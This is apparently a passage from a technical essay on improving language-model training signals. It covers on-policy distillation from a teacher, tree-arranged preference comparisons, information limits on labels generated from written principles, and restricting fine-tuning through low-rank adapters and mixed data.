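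The teacher's answers do not have to be correct. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved students even when it solved none of the training problems, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student did not help even when it solved all of them. The paper attributes this to the student learning where the teacher is certain and where it is not.

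Supervising a selected subset of tokens can work better than supervising all of them, as *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports for four pairs of models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's signal pointed in a more useful direction on wrong answers than on right ones, where it tended to be noisy. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), however, argues that the signal becomes unreliable after an answer has gone wrong, because the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistake and correcting it. Both can be true if the most useful signal comes at the tokens that begin a mistake. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the student's mistake but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

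Thinking Machines Lab calls this signal "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what its teacher would probably do. The student therefore cannot exploit errors in a separate reward model, but it still learns the teacher's faults.

### Comparisons arranged as a tree

Changing which answers people compare can add constraint without requiring more detailed judgements. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared independently written answers with answers arranged in a tree. To build the tree, a model writes an answer, then writes alternative continuations from points partway through it. The complete answers therefore often share an opening, which a labeller can skip.

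Their theory treats possible answers as points in a network. Some links come from comparisons, and others from similarities that the pretrained model already recognises. The uncertainty about the reward gap between two answers depends on the uncertainty along the links that connect them. For varied tasks with highly uncertain links, the tree reduces the bound on average uncertainty by a factor of

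(log n)^(1−α) / log log n,

where n is the number of comparisons and α, between 0 and 1, describes how fast uncertainty within groups of answers falls as the groups become finer. With 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.4. It also compares two upper bounds and leaves out constants. When the links carry very little uncertainty, independent answers do better on such tasks, and on less varied tasks the two arrangements tie.

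In experiments with about 20,000 comparisons per task, models trained with the tree-based reward model beat those trained with the other reward model 65 per cent of the time on average, with win rates of 74 per cent for conversation, 63 per cent for mathematics and 58 per cent for summarising dialogues. Labellers would also have had 21 per cent less text to read on average, though no less for the summaries. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the main comparison, so these win rates measure agreement with GPT-4, and people might benefit less from the tree-based method.

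### Labels that a model writes from principles

A model can also judge answers against principles that people have written, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Let W be what people want, P the written principles, K what the labelling model already knows, and L the labels it produces. The labels depend on W only through P and K, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(W; L) ≤ I(W; P, K),

where I is the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. A million labels generated from a page of principles contain no more information about people's wishes than the page and the model already did.

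They can still change behaviour, because a model may have knowledge that its usual answers do not reflect. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this with a related kind of model-generated feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 85 per cent on an instruction-following test, but 79 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Distillation with the original model as teacher raised that score to 83 per cent, and the score on questions about the documents from 36 to 41 per cent. The small models that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents corrected also learned mostly from rules and their own outputs.

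When a model generates the labels, a generalisation bound also limits the student's disagreement with that model rather than with people. With enough generated labels, the student can match the model almost perfectly, but it may still disagree with people as often as the model does. If the model disagrees with people on 5 per cent of cases, another million generated labels will not reduce that rate.

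Human labels are therefore valuable for checking the labelling model. A random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate roughly how often the model disagrees with people, no matter how many labels it goes on to write. The check has to be repeated if the mix of prompts changes.

### Restricting what training may change

A developer can also keep the same labels and choose the model from a smaller class of functions. The trained model's true risk is the lowest true risk in the class plus the extra risk from not finding the best function. A smaller class reduces this extra risk but can raise the lowest risk in the class.

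The earlier rule was "follow fact 3", with an exception for inputs where facts 4 to 10 are all yes. A learner limited to functions of three facts cannot express that exception, however many labels it gets. The class of all functions of eight facts includes the right rule, but it has more than 2^256 members, so singling one out can take over 256 labels. The class of one-fact rules, each with a single exception for inputs where certain facts are all yes, also includes the right rule and has only about 20,000 members. To choose that class, however, the developer would have to know what form the exception takes.

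For language models, the usual restriction is a low-rank adapter. Very small adapters can be enough for some corrections, and they make certified bounds possible. However, limiting the number of trained weights does not limit how much behaviour changes. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an adapter on its company documents, the model learned less about them than with full training and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The performance lost by using an adapter also varied with the training method. In mathematics, a rank-32 adapter trailed full training by 13 per cent after fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but by 6 per cent after on-policy distillation.

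Developers can restrict behaviour more directly by penalising departures from the original model, or by mixing in examples of what should stay the same. The original model can write those examples, so they need no human labels. In the company-documents experiment, a mixture with at least 30 per cent chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. Even fine-tuning a model only on its own unmodified answers made it worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab suggests this may happen because every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model a little, and its earlier answers gradually stop being examples of its current behaviour.
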